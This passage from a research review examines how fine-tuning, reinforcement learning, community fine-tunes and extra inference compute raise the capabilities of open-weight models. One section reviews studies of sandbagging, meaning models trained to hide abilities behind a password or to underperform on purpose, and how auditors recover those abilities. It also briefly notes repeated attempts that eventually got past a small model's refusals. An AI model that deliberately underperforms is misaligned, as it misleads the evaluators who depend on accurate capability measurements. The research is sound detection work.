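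Wu, Xuan and colleagues (*The Invisible Leash*, 2025) then gave the starting model and two ProRL versions up to thousands of attempts at each of about 3,400 questions. The second version solved 48 questions that the starting model never solved, but failed 175 that the starting model did solve. Most of the improvement was in reliability. On a hard graph-colouring puzzle, the first ProRL version was right on 96% of single attempts and the starting model on 12%, but both solved every question within 2,048 attempts. On three other puzzle types, the first ProRL version still led at the largest number of attempts shown.

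For the effective capability of published weights, the 48 questions gained through fine-tuning matter more than the 175 lost. Anyone who has the fine-tuned model can also download the original and use whichever works better, so the losses don't reduce what they can do. Wu and colleagues treat the losses as outweighing the gains, which is fair if the question is whether the fine-tuned model can replace the original.

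Researchers trained the same starting model on the same set of mathematics problems, using either reinforcement learning or supervised fine-tuning. On MinervaMath, reinforcement learning scored higher on single attempts (40.8% to 36.0%), but supervised fine-tuning scored higher at 256 attempts (66.9% to 55.2%).

Some of the limits seem to come from how people usually run reinforcement learning. In *BroRL*, Liu, Lu and colleagues (2025) took a ProRL model that had stopped improving after 3,000 steps. More training of the same kind made it worse, but it began improving again when they raised the number of attempts per problem from 16 to 512. A larger group of attempts is more likely to include a rare success that the model can learn from.

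In *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) explain why many-attempt scores fall. If a model solves a problem once in eight attempts, its estimated chance of solving it within 256 is already almost 100%. Further training on that problem cannot expand what the model can solve, but it narrows the range of answers. Between the 5th and 20th passes through the training data, the average single-attempt score on two hard tests rose from 37.3% to 37.7%, while the score at 256 attempts fell from 75.2% to 70.6%. The model became able to solve some problems that the starting model had failed 256 times, but it stopped solving a larger number of others, so the average did not show the gains. When the researchers trained only on problems with no successes so far, the 256-attempt score on difficult tests rose above the starting model's.

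Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) report the clearest case of a new ability in *RL Grokking Recipe*. They adapted puzzles from an old computer game into a programming language they created, which no model could have seen in pre-training. A Qwen model with 4 billion parameters solved none of the 100 test puzzles in one family, even with 128 attempts at each. Ordinary reinforcement learning also failed, because the model never produced a success to reward.

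The researchers then gave partial credit for each test that a program passed. Progress soon levelled off with almost no complete solutions, but the model had learned enough for them to switch back to all-or-nothing rewards. For about 450 more steps, fewer than 1% of attempts succeeded. Then the success rate rose abruptly, and the trained model solved the whole family of puzzles.

That result depended on a check that could award partial credit. In a separate task, simulating bouncing balls, the team's trained models handled harder versions and some new combinations of familiar features, but did badly when a problem needed a different kind of solution. *OMEGA* (2025) found much the same in mathematics. Reinforcement learning improved individual skills, but accuracy on problems that required a new strategy mostly stayed near zero.

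Qu suggests that the disagreement arises partly because researchers studied models that started with different abilities. If a model already produces complete solutions occasionally, reinforcement learning makes them more frequent. If it has all the component skills but never combines them, it may or may not learn to do so during training. If it lacks a component skill, someone has to supply it first, for example through supervised fine-tuning or distillation.

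Researchers have not yet settled whether reinforcement learning can teach a model to combine skills it already has. Qu cites experiments in which it taught a model to combine two functions the model already knew. But in *Select and Improve* (2026), models learned to chain three to five problems together only if supervised fine-tuning had first shown them chains of two. Without those examples, reinforcement learning brought no improvement, even though the models had the separate skills. It seems that most reinforcement learning so far has made existing abilities more reliable, that well-designed training can sometimes go further, and that distillation is the more dependable way to add new abilities.

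### Models trained to hide an ability

Nobody knows in advance which abilities are hidden in an ordinary model. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) therefore hid some on purpose. They trained models of about 7 billion parameters to answer well when a prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model when it didn't. They then tried to recover the hidden ability without the password, already knowing how well the models could perform with it.

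Fine-tuning on a single good demonstration often recovered most of the hidden ability in programming and mathematics. Recovering it on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, took a few hundred examples, perhaps because a one-letter answer carries so little information. Fine-tuning on demonstrations from one subject often recovered ability in other subjects too.

Recovery was less reliable without good demonstrations. When the examples came from a weaker model, performance stayed below the hidden level no matter how many examples were used. Reinforcement learning worked only if the locked model already succeeded sometimes. It did poorly in mathematics when the locked model imitated a model that could solve almost none of the problems. In a small test, toy models that had the lock from the start of training needed two to four times as many examples as those that acquired it through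 later fine-tuning.

Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, ran a contest at the UK AI Security Institute. One team trained five models, some of which deliberately underperformed, and another team tried to identify those models. Prompting did not reliably restore full performance. Fine-tuning on one correct demonstration from the same test restored it in every deliberately underperforming model, although for one of them the researchers established this only after the contest.

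That model performed below its ability on only one test, a set of computer security puzzles, and training it on other tasks did not bring out the hidden ability. Training models not to refuse requests also failed to do this, although it had worked in some earlier experiments, including some in Hofstätter and colleagues' *The Elicitation Game* (2025).

The same contest showed how hard it can be to tell whether fine-tuning uncovers an existing ability or adds a new one. The password raised the selectively locked model's score on the security puzzles by 13 points, but fine-tuning on one demonstration raised it by about 35. The same kind of fine-tuning raised an unlocked model's GPQA score by 10 points. Taylor and colleagues could therefore remove the underperformance but could not tell which models had hidden abilities. They also warn that deliberately locked models may be easier to unlock than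 models that underperform for other reasons.

### What testing before release could find

If later fine-tuning only uncovers ability a model already has, the developer could in principle find that ability before publishing the weights. The developer would need to fine-tune the model on good demonstrations of the task itself, since training on related tasks can miss an ability, and then check how often the model succeeds over many attempts. This search is least reliable for tasks that nobody can yet demonstrate well, where the developer has to rely on reinforcement learning and the model's occasional successes.

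Repeated testing alone can miss an ability. Before training, the Qwen model that Sun and colleagues used failed every puzzle in all 128 attempts, so a developer relying on that test would have concluded that the model lacked the ability. Someone could have found the ability by running the same training before release, but only if they had thought of the method and had a check that gave partial credit.

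Tests at release cannot detect ability that a model will later learn from a newer teacher, as the Qwen coding model learned some of its ability, because that ability is not yet in the weights. A developer can distil from the best teacher available on release day to see how readily its model learns, but it cannot measure what a stronger teacher will add a year later.

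## How much community fine-tunes gain over the models they start from

Hugging Face hosts more than two million models, many of them fine-tunes of a few popular releases. Anyone can upload a model, with or without test results. In *Discovering Hidden Gems in Model Repositories*, Kahana, Horwitz and Hoshen (2026) ran just over 2,000 models on the same questions to see whether any fine-tunes beat the versions most people download.

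### A test of 2,000 fine-tunes

The models descend from four releases: Qwen2.5 3B, Qwen2.5 7B, Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. For each release, Kahana and colleagues selected up to 400 full fine-tunes and 400 adapters, taking the 300 most popular of each kind and 100 more at random. Many failed to download or run, which left between 280 models (Mistral) and 650 (Qwen2.5 7B) per release.

Each model answered 2,500 questions, 500 from each of five tests. Two were GSM8K, the set of school-level word problems, and MMLU, the test of general knowledge. The others covered school science, writing short Python programs, and working out what a word in a sentence refers to. The researchers ran every model with and without its own system prompt (standing instructions that come before the user's question) and kept the better result for each test.

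They then compared the best of the most-downloaded versions, which are mostly the official ones, with the best of the rarely downloaded fine-tunes. The best fine-tune in mathematics may not be the best across all five tests.

| Starting model | Mathematics, popular version | Mathematics, best fine-tune | Gain | All five tests, popular version | All five tests, best fine-tune | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
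| Qwen2.5 3B | 83.5% | 89.0% | +5.5 | 71.6% | 73.2% | +1.6 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 89.7% | 92.1% | +2.4 | 78.3% | 79.1% | +0.8 |
| Mistral 7B | 40.6% | 80.7% | +40.1 | 55.6% | 69.6% | +14.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 83.2% | 96.0% | +12.8 | 71.3% | 74.7% | +3.4 |

Every release had a fine-tune that beat the popular versions on each test and overall, but the overall gains were small except for Mistral. Most of the large improvements came from specialized fine-tunes, some of which are community work only in a loose sense. For example, the Llama fine-tune that scored 96.0% in mathematics is an official release by the chip company Nvidia.

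The best Mistral fine-tune had the largest gain, 40 points, but it still did slightly worse in mathematics than the popular version of Qwen2.5 3B, a newer model with less than half as many parameters.

### The typical fine-tune does worse than the official version

A model picked at random from the Llama group scored 60.1% on average across the five tests, 11 points below the best popular version. The gap was about 13 points for Mistral and Qwen 3B, and 18 for Qwen 7B. Because the researchers favoured popular models and dropped those that would not run, a random upload from the whole site would probably score even lower.

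Some of these fine-tunes may be better than their test scores indicate. The researchers allowed only 50 tokens for a multiple-choice answer, so a model trained to reason first could reach the limit before it answered. Other fine-tunes serve purposes that the five tests don't cover, such as conversation in another language. Even so, Kahana and colleagues judged that most uploads are poor or broken.

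Few fine-tunes did better than the best popular version, which ranked about 41st of 617 models in the Llama group and 30th of 650 in the Qwen 7B group. The share that did better was sizeable only in the Mistral group, where the best popular version ranked 62nd of 280.

Users would also have struggled to find the best fine-tunes. For each of the four releases, the study identified a winner on each test and an overall winner, 24 in all. Nineteen of them came with no performance figures, and three had figures only for tests in Southeast Asian languages. The remaining two were Nvidia's mathematics model and the best Qwen 3B model at Python, whose description gave scores for Fortran, a different programming language.

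Someone could still find a strong model with relatively little testing. Kahana and colleagues devised a search that tests every model on the same few questions, keeps the best 100, and narrows the field further with more questions in each round. With an average of 50 questions per model, it typically found one of the best three or four. For the Llama group, that means about 31,000 short answers, compared with 1.5 million for testing every model in full. Because a person who wants the most capable version needs only one good fine-tune, the poor quality of the average upload offers little protection.

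### How picking the winner inflates the gain

Kahana and colleagues used the same questions to pick each winner and to score it, so its score includes some luck, as in the earlier example of 20 fine-tunes. The effect is smaller with tests of this size. If 100 fine-tunes all had a true score of 90% in mathematics and each answered its own random set of 500 questions, the best would appear to have gained 3.4 points on average. With a true score of 78% and 2,500 questions, the apparent gain would be about two points.

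This example overstates the problem because it gives each model different questions. In the study, the models answered the same questions, so an unusually easy set would have raised every model's score, including the official version's. Luck could still account for much of Qwen 7B's 2.4-point gain in mathematics and 0.8-point gain overall, but not for gains of 12.8 or 40.1 points. Some fine-tunes may have been trained on GSM8K's test questions, which have been public since 2021, and that could explain part of these larger gains.

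The study could also have missed larger gains. It covered only a sample of each model's fine-tunes, and it used tests on which the newer models already did well. It capped mathematics answers at 512 tokens, which is too short for the long reasoning behind most of the recent progress models have made in mathematics.

### The older leaderboard record

Similar evidence exists from the first years of open-weight models. Hugging Face used to rank submitted models by their average score on six tests, including GSM8K and MMLU. *Is Open Source the Future of AI?* (Vake, Šinik et al., 2025) used this leaderboard's data to measure how much fine-tunes had improved on the popular models they came from.

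Mistral 7B and the 7-billion-parameter version of Meta's first Llama model improved the most, by about 15% each. Llama 3 8B improved by more than 10% within days of its release. Microsoft's Phi-3 models barely improved, and Vake and colleagues suggest that Microsoft may already have optimised them about as far as it could. After allowing for the number of fine-tunes each model attracted, they found that the community used up most of the useful approaches within about a month.

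These figures have the same upward bias, and probably more of it. The data covers only models that their makers chose to enter, and when an entry had several scores, Vake and colleagues kept the highest. Meta also released the first Llama without a chat version, so part of its gain came from instruction training that the community had to supply and that developers now do themselves.

### Outside teams against the developer's own version

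Comparing a serious retraining effort with the developer's official release version is a fairer test of what outsiders can add. A pre-trained model is a poor baseline because it does badly on many tests simply because it hasn't had instruction training.

The Chinese company Z.ai published GLM-4.5-Air, a model with 106 billion parameters, both before and after post-training, so other developers' post-training can be compared with its own. The American company Prime Intellect took the pre-trained model, did all the post-training itself, and described the result in *INTELLECT-3* (Senghaas, Obeid and colleagues, 2025). It used supervised fine-tuning on public data, much of it reasoning written by DeepSeek-R1, followed by reinforcement learning in mathematics, programming, science and other subjects. The work used 512 H200 GPUs for two months, including preliminary experiments. If the GPUs ran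 the whole time, that is about 750,000 GPU-hours, or $1.5 million at $2 an hour, far more than most people who upload fine-tunes can afford.

INTELLECT-3 beat Z.ai's own version on all six tests that Prime Intellect ran. It scored 88.0% against 82.0% on the 2025 AIME, 69.3% against 61.5% on LiveCodeBench v6 (a set of competition programming problems), and 74.4% against 73.3% on GPQA. It also scored higher in mathematics than the DeepSeek model that generated much of INTELLECT-3's training data, which scored 73.4% on the 2025 AIME. INTELLECT-3's scores were still rising when training ended.

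Some of that lead may come from low baseline scores. Prime Intellect measured the larger GLM-4.5 at 85.8% on the 2024 AIME, while *GLM-4.5* (2025) reports 91.0%. It also measured gpt-oss-120b at 77.7% on the 2025 AIME, below the 92.5% that OpenAI reported at the high reasoning level. For GLM-4.5-Air, *VibeThinker-3B* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) lists scores of 83.3% on the 2025 AIME, 70.7% on LiveCodeBench and 75.0% on GPQA, gathered from published reports and leaderboards. Against those scores, INTELLECT-3 is ahead in mathematics and slightly behind on the other two. Prime Intellect ran all the models in the same settings, but those settings may have suited some models better than others. The safest estimate is that INTELLECT-3 gained about five points in mathematics and little or nothing elsewhere.

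Cursor, which sells a programming tool, built a commercial product on open weights. Its *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes how the company started from Kimi K2.5, a model with about a trillion parameters that the Chinese company Moonshot AI had released earlier that year. Cursor continued the pre-training on a large body of code, then used reinforcement learning on programming tasks inside a copy of the scaffold its customers use.

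| Test | Kimi K2.5 in Cursor's scaffold | Kimi K2.5 as Moonshot reported it | Composer 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CursorBench | 36.0% | None | 61.3% |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 65.1% | 73.0% | 73.7% |
| Terminal-Bench | 47.3% | 50.8% | 61.7% |

The size of the gain depends heavily on the benchmark and the baseline. On SWE-bench Multilingual, which tests repairs to public software in several programming languages, Composer 2 scored 8.6 points higher than Kimi K2.5 did in Cursor's scaffold, but only 0.7 points higher than the score Moonshot reported for Kimi K2.5. On Terminal-Bench, which tests varied command-line tasks, it gained at least 10.9 points over either baseline.

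The 25-point gain came on CursorBench, which Cursor made from its own engineers' work. Its tasks are larger and vaguer than those in public tests. The typical solution changes 181 lines of code, compared with 7 to 10 in two versions of SWE-bench. Because the code is private, the answers are unlikely to have been in Kimi K2.5's training data. But Cursor designed the retraining to resemble how people use its product, so part of the gain probably comes from training on this scaffold and this style of request. Outsiders cannot rerun the test. By Cursor's figures, the retrained model scored slightly higher than Claude Opus 4.6 (58.2%), a leading closed model at the time, and slightly lower than GPT-5.4 (63.9%).

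To choose a starting model, Cursor compared Kimi K2.5, GLM-5 and DeepSeek-V3.2 on their knowledge of code, their ability to keep track of many edits, and how well they predicted the text of its private code. It ignored their scores on tests of long, independent programming work because reinforcement learning can change those abilities so much that release-day scores are poor predictors of the final result.

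### Small mathematics models

The largest documented gains are in competition mathematics, on models small enough to train for a few thousand dollars. *Tiny Model, Big Logic* (Xu, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) describes VibeThinker-1.5B, which the Chinese social media company Sina Weibo built from Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B. Training took about 3,900 GPU-hours, cost $7,800, and raised the model's score on the 2025 AIME from 4.3% to 74.4%. DeepSeek's original R1 model, with over 400 times as many parameters, scored 70.0%.

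Qwen published the starting model in September 2024, before the 2025 AIME took place, so this result cannot be explained by test questions in that model's training data. Xu and colleagues also removed any of their own training examples that shared ten consecutive words with the tests.

But the starting score is misleadingly low. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B is a pre-trained model, and it scored 16.4% on GPQA, less than guessing would give. It evidently often failed to give a usable answer, so part of the later gain came from learning to answer at all. Qwen's own instruction-following version had already made some of that gain. It scored 75.8% on the MATH test, according to the *Qwen2.5-Math Technical Report* (2024), while the pre-trained model scored 58.5%. VibeThinker scored 95.0% on MATH-500, a subset of the same test, which is about 19 points above the instruction-following version and 36 above the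 pre-trained model.

Several teams had worked on the same pre-trained weights before Weibo did. DeepSeek's distilled version scored 22.7% on the 2025 AIME. DeepScaleR, which Berkeley researchers trained from DeepSeek's version for about $4,500, reached 31.5%, and NVIDIA's much longer ProRL training reached 33.3%. Weibo's VibeThinker then more than doubled ProRL's score, although the earlier results had made the underlying model seem close to its limit. VibeThinker used about as many GPU-hours as DeepScaleR, though on newer chips.

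Xu and colleagues attribute the gain to a training method that rewards variety. During supervised fine-tuning, they kept the versions of the model that produced the greatest variety of correct solutions, then merged them before starting reinforcement learning. Most of their data came from public collections, which had improved during 2025, so better data may explain some of the gain. Whatever the cause, Vake and colleagues' finding that gains level off within a month does not hold for mathematics.

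These are also published scores, and retesting could shrink the differences. In the AIME tests by Hochlehnert and colleagues described earlier, DeepScaleR gained about 8 points on the 2024 exam, compared with nearly 15 in the figures *Tiny Model, Big Logic* lists.

Weibo repeated the exercise in June 2026 with VibeThinker-3B, built on the pre-trained version of Qwen2.5-Coder-3B, a small relative of the 32-billion-parameter programming model from late 2024. Its developers compared it with Qwen3.5-4B, a newer and slightly larger model from Alibaba:

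| Test | Qwen3.5-4B | VibeThinker-3B |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 AIME | 84.0% | 94.3% |
| LiveCodeBench v6 | 62.0% | 80.2% |
| GPQA | 76.2% | 70.2% |

VibeThinker-3B also passed 123 of 128 attempts at programming problems from contests held in April and May 2026, so it had not simply memorised old tests. It was weak on GPQA, where DeepSeek-V3.2, a far larger model that it matched on the AIME, scored 82.4%. Its developers think this is because a small model can hold the methods of reasoning, but storing facts takes many more parameters. If they are right, fine-tuning can make an old small model excellent at problems with checkable answers while leaving large gaps in what it knows.

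### Whether weak or old post-training explains the gains

Fine-tuning by outsiders may help most where the developer's own post-training was weak or has become outdated, and much of the evidence fits this hypothesis. Mistral 7B, from 2023, gained far more than the two Qwen models from 2024, and the first Llama gained more than Phi-3. INTELLECT-3 improved only modestly on Z.ai's version, which was a few months old and already trained to reason at length.

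A low starting score also leaves more room to improve. Qwen 7B already got 89.7% of the mathematics questions right, so it could have gained at most 10.3 points. One way to allow for this is to measure the share of the starting model's errors that the best fine-tune removed. In mathematics, the share was 76% for Llama, 68% for Mistral, 33% for Qwen 3B and 23% for Qwen 7B. Llama overtakes Mistral on this measure, perhaps because Nvidia put more effort into its Llama fine-tune than most uploaders could. Across all five tests, Mistral still leads with 32% of errors removed, compared with 12% for Llama and 4% to 6% for the Qwen models.

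Four releases are too few to separate the effect of the developer's effort from that of the model's age. An older model has had more time to attract good fine-tunes, and people who fine-tune it later have better data and stronger teacher models. Age seems to matter even when the earlier post-training was good. DeepSeek's distillation was among the best available in January 2025, but by November VibeThinker-1.5B had scored more than 50 points higher on the 2025 AIME.

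Composer 2 is the hardest case for the hypothesis. Cursor built it from Kimi K2.5, which was only months old and which Moonshot had already trained extensively for programming. Composer 2 scored only slightly above Moonshot's own figure for Kimi K2.5 on a well-known public test, but it improved a great deal on the kind of work Cursor cared about. Good post-training therefore seems to limit later gains mainly on the tasks the developer trained for. A model with strong official scores can still have plenty of room to improve on tasks its developer neglected or chose to avoid, which may include dangerous ones.

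## Spending more computation when the model is used

People can also raise a released model's scores without changing its weights, by using more computation on each task. They can let the model reason for longer, have it try again until an attempt passes a check, take a vote among its answers, or have a second model pick the best one. The last three methods start from many attempts at the same task, and their value depends heavily on how well they pick out a correct answer.

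### Longer reasoning

On most tests OpenAI ran on gpt-oss, accuracy rose by about the same amount each time the reasoning grew longer by the same factor, but that amount varied widely between tests. Moving gpt-oss-120b from the low to the high reasoning level added 42 points on the 2025 AIME and 13 points on GPQA (67.1% to 80.1%). It added only four on MMLU (85.9% to 90.0%), and on a set of health conversations validated by doctors, the score fell from 90.6% to 89.9%. Longer reasoning probably helps least when the model already knows the answer or lacks a fact it needs.

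Models also differ in how long their answers can get before extra length stops helping. In *Scaling Test-Time Compute to Achieve IOI Gold Medal with Open-Weight Models*, Samadi, Ficek and colleagues (2025) tested several models on the 2025 International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), a programming contest for school students. The score of gpt-oss-120b kept rising up to its limit of 120,000 tokens per answer, while Qwen3-235B stopped improving at about 48,000.

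*The Art of Scaling Test-Time Compute for Large Language Models* (Agarwal, Sengupta and Chakraborty, 2025) compared short and long attempts by eight open models. On harder questions, DeepSeek-R1 was right in 61% of its short attempts and 48% of its long ones, while Qwen3-32B was right in 22% and 45%. A model may produce a long attempt because it is failing to solve the question, so these figures don't show that cutting R1's reasoning short would improve its results.

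### Repeated attempts

A model that solves a task with probability *p* on each independent attempt has a pass@k of 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. If *p* is 5%, pass@k is 40% for 10 attempts and 92% for 50.

Testers don't know *p*. They could run *N* attempts, count the successes *c*, and put *c*/*N* into the formula, but on average the result would be too low. Most papers instead use

$$\widehat{\text{pass@}k}=1-\frac{\binom{N-c}{k}}{\binom{N}{k}}.$$

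The fraction is the share of all possible groups of *k* recorded attempts that contain no success. If 1 of 20 attempts succeeded, half of the groups of 10 include it, so the estimate of pass@10 is 50%. Putting 5% into the simple formula would give 40%. The group-based method is unbiased, meaning that it is right on average over many repetitions of the test. It requires *N* to be at least *k*, so it can't estimate success for more attempts than the tester ran.

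*Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024) tested open models with many attempts at each problem, up to 10,000 on some benchmarks and 250 on SWE-bench Lite, a set of 300 software issues. DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct solved 15.9% of these issues with one attempt and 56% with 250. The best system at the time solved 43% with one attempt. Each DeepSeek attempt cost $0.0072, so 250 attempts at every issue would cost about $540. An issue counted as solved if any of the patches passed the benchmark's own tests, which a programmer with a new bug would not have.

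Repeated attempts do not help a model that lacks the ability altogether. The Pythia models, an older open family with little training on code, solved none of a set of competition programming problems, even with 10,000 attempts at each problem.

### Why real curves are flatter

Because a benchmark mixes easy and hard tasks, its average score rises more slowly over repeated attempts than the formula for a single task would predict. In *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, Iyengar (2026) reports that Meta's Llama-3-8B succeeded on an average of 27% of attempts across 128 problems sampled from MATH. If all the problems were equally hard, the model would solve 96% of them within 10 attempts. It solved 61%, because it almost never solves 44 of the problems.

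Brown and colleagues found that a simple law often fitted the resulting curves:

$$c\approx\exp(ak^b).$$

Here *c* is coverage, the share of tasks solved at least once in *k* attempts, and *a* and *b* are negative numbers fitted to each model and benchmark. As *k* grows, −log *c* shrinks as a power of *k*. If *b* is −0.3, for example, making ten times as many attempts halves −log *c*, which is close to the share of unsolved tasks when that share is small. The law fitted some curves poorly, including one for formal mathematical proofs.

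The chance of failing any single task falls exponentially with more attempts, but the law describes a slower improvement in the average across tasks. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, showed that tasks with very low success rates cause this difference. The model soon solves the easy tasks, and further progress depends on how many tasks it solves once in a thousand or once in a million attempts. They also explained why repeated attempts to get past the refusals of a small Llama model were an exception. The attempts eventually succeeded with every request in the test, and because no group of requests was nearly impossible, the success rate rose faster than the law predicts.

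### The need for a reliable check

Repeated attempts are useful only if someone can tell which one succeeded. A proof checker can do this for formal mathematics. Success is just as clear in many cybersecurity tasks, as Wei, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) point out in *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents*. Unit tests are less reliable because a wrong program can pass them.

A checker that passes some wrong answers puts a ceiling on success, however many attempts the model makes. Suppose the checker passes every right answer and a share *f* of the wrong ones, and the user picks at random among the answers that pass. Each attempt then passes with probability *s* = *p* + *f*(1 − *p*), and Iyengar's formula for the chance of ending up with a right answer becomes

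$$S_k=\frac{p}{s}\left(1-(1-s)^k\right).$$

The table compares this ceiling with the effect of mixed difficulty, using invented numbers. The average single-attempt success rate is 5% in every column.

| Attempts | Equal tasks, perfect checker | Half the tasks at 9.9% and half at 0.1%, perfect checker | Equal tasks, checker passes 5% of wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| 10 | 40% | 33% | 33% |
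| 100 | 99% | 55% | 51% |
| 1,000 | 100% | 82% | 51% |

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, measured how far repeated attempts can raise a model's accuracy on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems. They accepted programs that passed the original tests, then ran a much larger set of tests to see which were correct. Programs from weaker models were more likely to pass the first set and fail the second. Some of these models could not have matched the accuracy of a single attempt by GPT-4o even with unlimited attempts. When the harm from accepting a wrong program was also counted, such as a bug in working software, the best number of attempts was often below 10, and for some weak models it was zero.

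The ceiling can also shift when the model changes. Iyengar found that 31% of GPT-4o's wrong programs passed HumanEval's original tests, compared with 1.5% for Vicuna-7B, a much weaker model. A stronger model's mistakes are presumably subtler. Testers who fine-tune a model should therefore remeasure their checker's error rate afterwards.

### Voting and learned judges

If no reliable check exists, the simplest substitute is majority voting, which returns the model's most common answer over many attempts. Suppose a model answers a question correctly on 30% of attempts. A vote over many attempts will almost always be right if no single wrong answer appears more than 5% of the time, but almost always wrong if one appears 40% of the time. In the second case, the user would do better with a single attempt.

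Voting stops helping once the most common answer to each question is clear. In experiments by Brown and colleagues, increasing the number of attempts per problem from 100 to 10,000 raised the share of MATH problems that Llama-3-8B solved at least once from 82.9% to 98.4%. But the accuracy of the best method for choosing an answer without a checker, whether by vote or with a scoring model, rose only from 40.5% to 41.4%.

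Newer models gain more from voting, but the extra attempts take a lot of computation. *Deep Think with Confidence* (Fu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports that a vote among 512 attempts raised Qwen3-8B's score on the 2025 AIME from 68% to 82% and used 100 million extra tokens. The same kind of vote raised gpt-oss-120b's score from 91.8% to 97.0%. Its score reached 99.9% when the vote counted only the 10% of attempts whose final stretch of text the model had been most confident in, and weighted them by confidence. But on HMMT, another mathematics contest, this method scored 88.9%, compared with 92.9% for a plain vote. The 99.9% was also the best result from several settings on a 30-question exam, so it was probably partly luck.

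Another way to weight votes is to cut each attempt off three quarters of the way through, let the model finish it again, and give more weight to answers that reappear. Iwase, Ichihara and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Chain-of-Thought via Prefix Consistency*, found that right answers reappear more often than wrong ones. On a set of hard science problems, gpt-oss-120b repeated 66% of its right answers and 22% of its wrong ones. If a question had only two possible answers, a vote weighted with those rates would pick the right one if it came up in more than about 25% of attempts, compared with more than 50% for a plain vote. In tests on five open models, the weighted vote typically matched the best accuracy of plain voting with 4.6 times fewer tokens.

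Extra computation can also fail to improve accuracy. Beam search keeps several partly written answers and extends the ones the model rates most probable. Agarwal and colleagues found that keeping more partial answers left accuracy flat or lowered it. On the 2024 AIME, Qwen3-235B scored 33.3% with beam search and 83.3% with a vote among eight ordinary attempts, although the two methods used similar numbers of tokens.

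A learned judge is a model that scores attempts or compares them in pairs. It can pick a rare right answer that a vote would miss, but it can also give a wrong answer the top score, and each new attempt adds another chance of that. If each wrong answer has a 1% chance of outscoring the only right one, the chance that at least one does is about 10% with ten wrong answers and about 95% with 300. More attempts also produce more right answers, so the result depends on whether right or wrong answers tend to get the highest scores.

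Shum, Hui and colleagues (2025), in *SWE-RM*, found that judges for coding agents trained on fewer than about 5,000 examples could pick worse solutions as the number of attempts grew, while those trained on more than 20,000 generally kept picking better ones. Their final judge, choosing among 32 attempts, raised one Qwen model's score on SWE-bench Verified from 51.6% to 62.0%.

Adding more judges helps only if they make different mistakes. Iyengar found that when eight language models judged answers to MATH-500, a third of the wrong answers were accepted by at least six of the eight. A majority vote of nine verdicts, each from a randomly chosen judge, was therefore barely better than a single verdict. On GPQA the judges' errors overlapped less, and nine verdicts raised the final score by 4.8 points when there were 64 attempts to choose from.

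The International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI) experiment shows that a good selection method can raise a model's score without changing its weights. Samadi and colleagues had gpt-oss-120b write up to 5,000 programs for each of the contest's 39 subtasks. They ran the programs on the same test inputs, grouped those that gave identical outputs, and had the model compare the groups in pairs. They then submitted at most 50 programs per problem, the limit for human contestants. The score rose from 332 points out of 600 with 50 programs per subtask to 447 with 5,000, enough for a gold medal. Submitting programs at random from the same 5,000 scored 300, and a method based on majority voting scored 314.

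Writing the programs and comparing them each took 7.3 billion tokens. At 50 cents per million tokens, the whole run would cost $7,300. That is too much for everyday programming but affordable for many organisations with one valuable problem to solve.

### What a release test should report

A score is weak evidence of a model's capability unless the computing budget is known. The same gpt-oss-120b weights earned a gold medal or fell more than 100 points short, depending on how many programs the model wrote. Release test results should therefore include the number of attempts, the token limit, the method of choosing an answer and the total cost. Wei and colleagues argue that assessments of cybersecurity risk should use a stated computing budget. The budget should also suit the task, since some real tasks allow only one try.

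After a model's release, the same money will probably buy more computation. Suppose a model solves a task on 1% of attempts and each attempt costs $1. A user who spends $100 has a 63% chance of at least one success. If the price falls to 10 cents, the same $100 buys 1,000 attempts, and success is almost certain. Better methods have the same effect as lower prices. The weighted vote, for example, needed 4.6 times fewer tokens.

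Testers should therefore keep raising the budget until the curve flattens, and publish the curve. In the table above, the second and third columns are almost equal at 100 attempts, but only the second is still rising. Testers also need to know why a curve flattened. A flat curve from voting may show only that voting has reached its limit, as it did for Llama-3-8B while coverage climbed to 98%. Someone with a better checker could later use the correct answers that voting missed. When testers know the correct answers, they should report coverage alongside the score from their selection method.

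Tasks with no successes need particular care, because more attempts may produce one. A model that solves a task on 0.3% of attempts has about a 75% chance of failing 100 times in a row, but a 95% chance of succeeding at least once in 1,000 attempts.

When a large test would take too much computation, testers can try to forecast the rest of the curve. Schaeffer and colleagues did this by estimating how single-attempt success rates vary across tasks. In simulations, their method needed 100 to 10,000 times less computation than fitting the curve directly. Iyengar's results suggest that such forecasts work better for coverage than for the final score. A power law fitted to 32 attempts per task predicted coverage at up to 8,192 attempts with an average error of 2.6 points. When a simulated checker sometimes passed wrong answers, the error in predicting the final score was 7.6 points, because the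 fitted curve kept rising after real success had levelled off. Modelling the checker's mistakes as well cut that error to 1.9 points.

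## Scaffolds and tools in software engineering

One task in SWE-bench Verified comes from xarray, a Python library for labelled arrays of numbers. A user reported that the `swap_dims` method, which should return a changed copy of a dataset, sometimes changed the original too. A programmer would search for the method, follow the calls it makes, change a line or two and run the tests. When a language model attempts the task, the scaffold carries out the searches, edits and test runs for it.

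### From bug report to patch

The scaffold behind SWE-Master, the 2026 rebuild of Qwen2.5-Coder-32B by Song and colleagues, offers three tools: a shell that runs commands, a file editor, and a command that submits the finished work. A repair goes like this:

1. The scaffold starts a container, which is an isolated copy of the project with all the software it needs, and sends the model the bug report and a description of the tools.
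2. The model replies with some reasoning and a command, such as a search for every line that mentions `swap_dims`. The scaffold runs the command and adds the output to the conversation.
3. After reading the relevant files, the model tells the editor which lines to replace.
4. The model writes a short script that reproduces the fault, runs it along with existing tests, and goes back to reading or editing if something fails.
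5. When the model submits, the scaffold saves the difference between the changed files and the originals as a patch.

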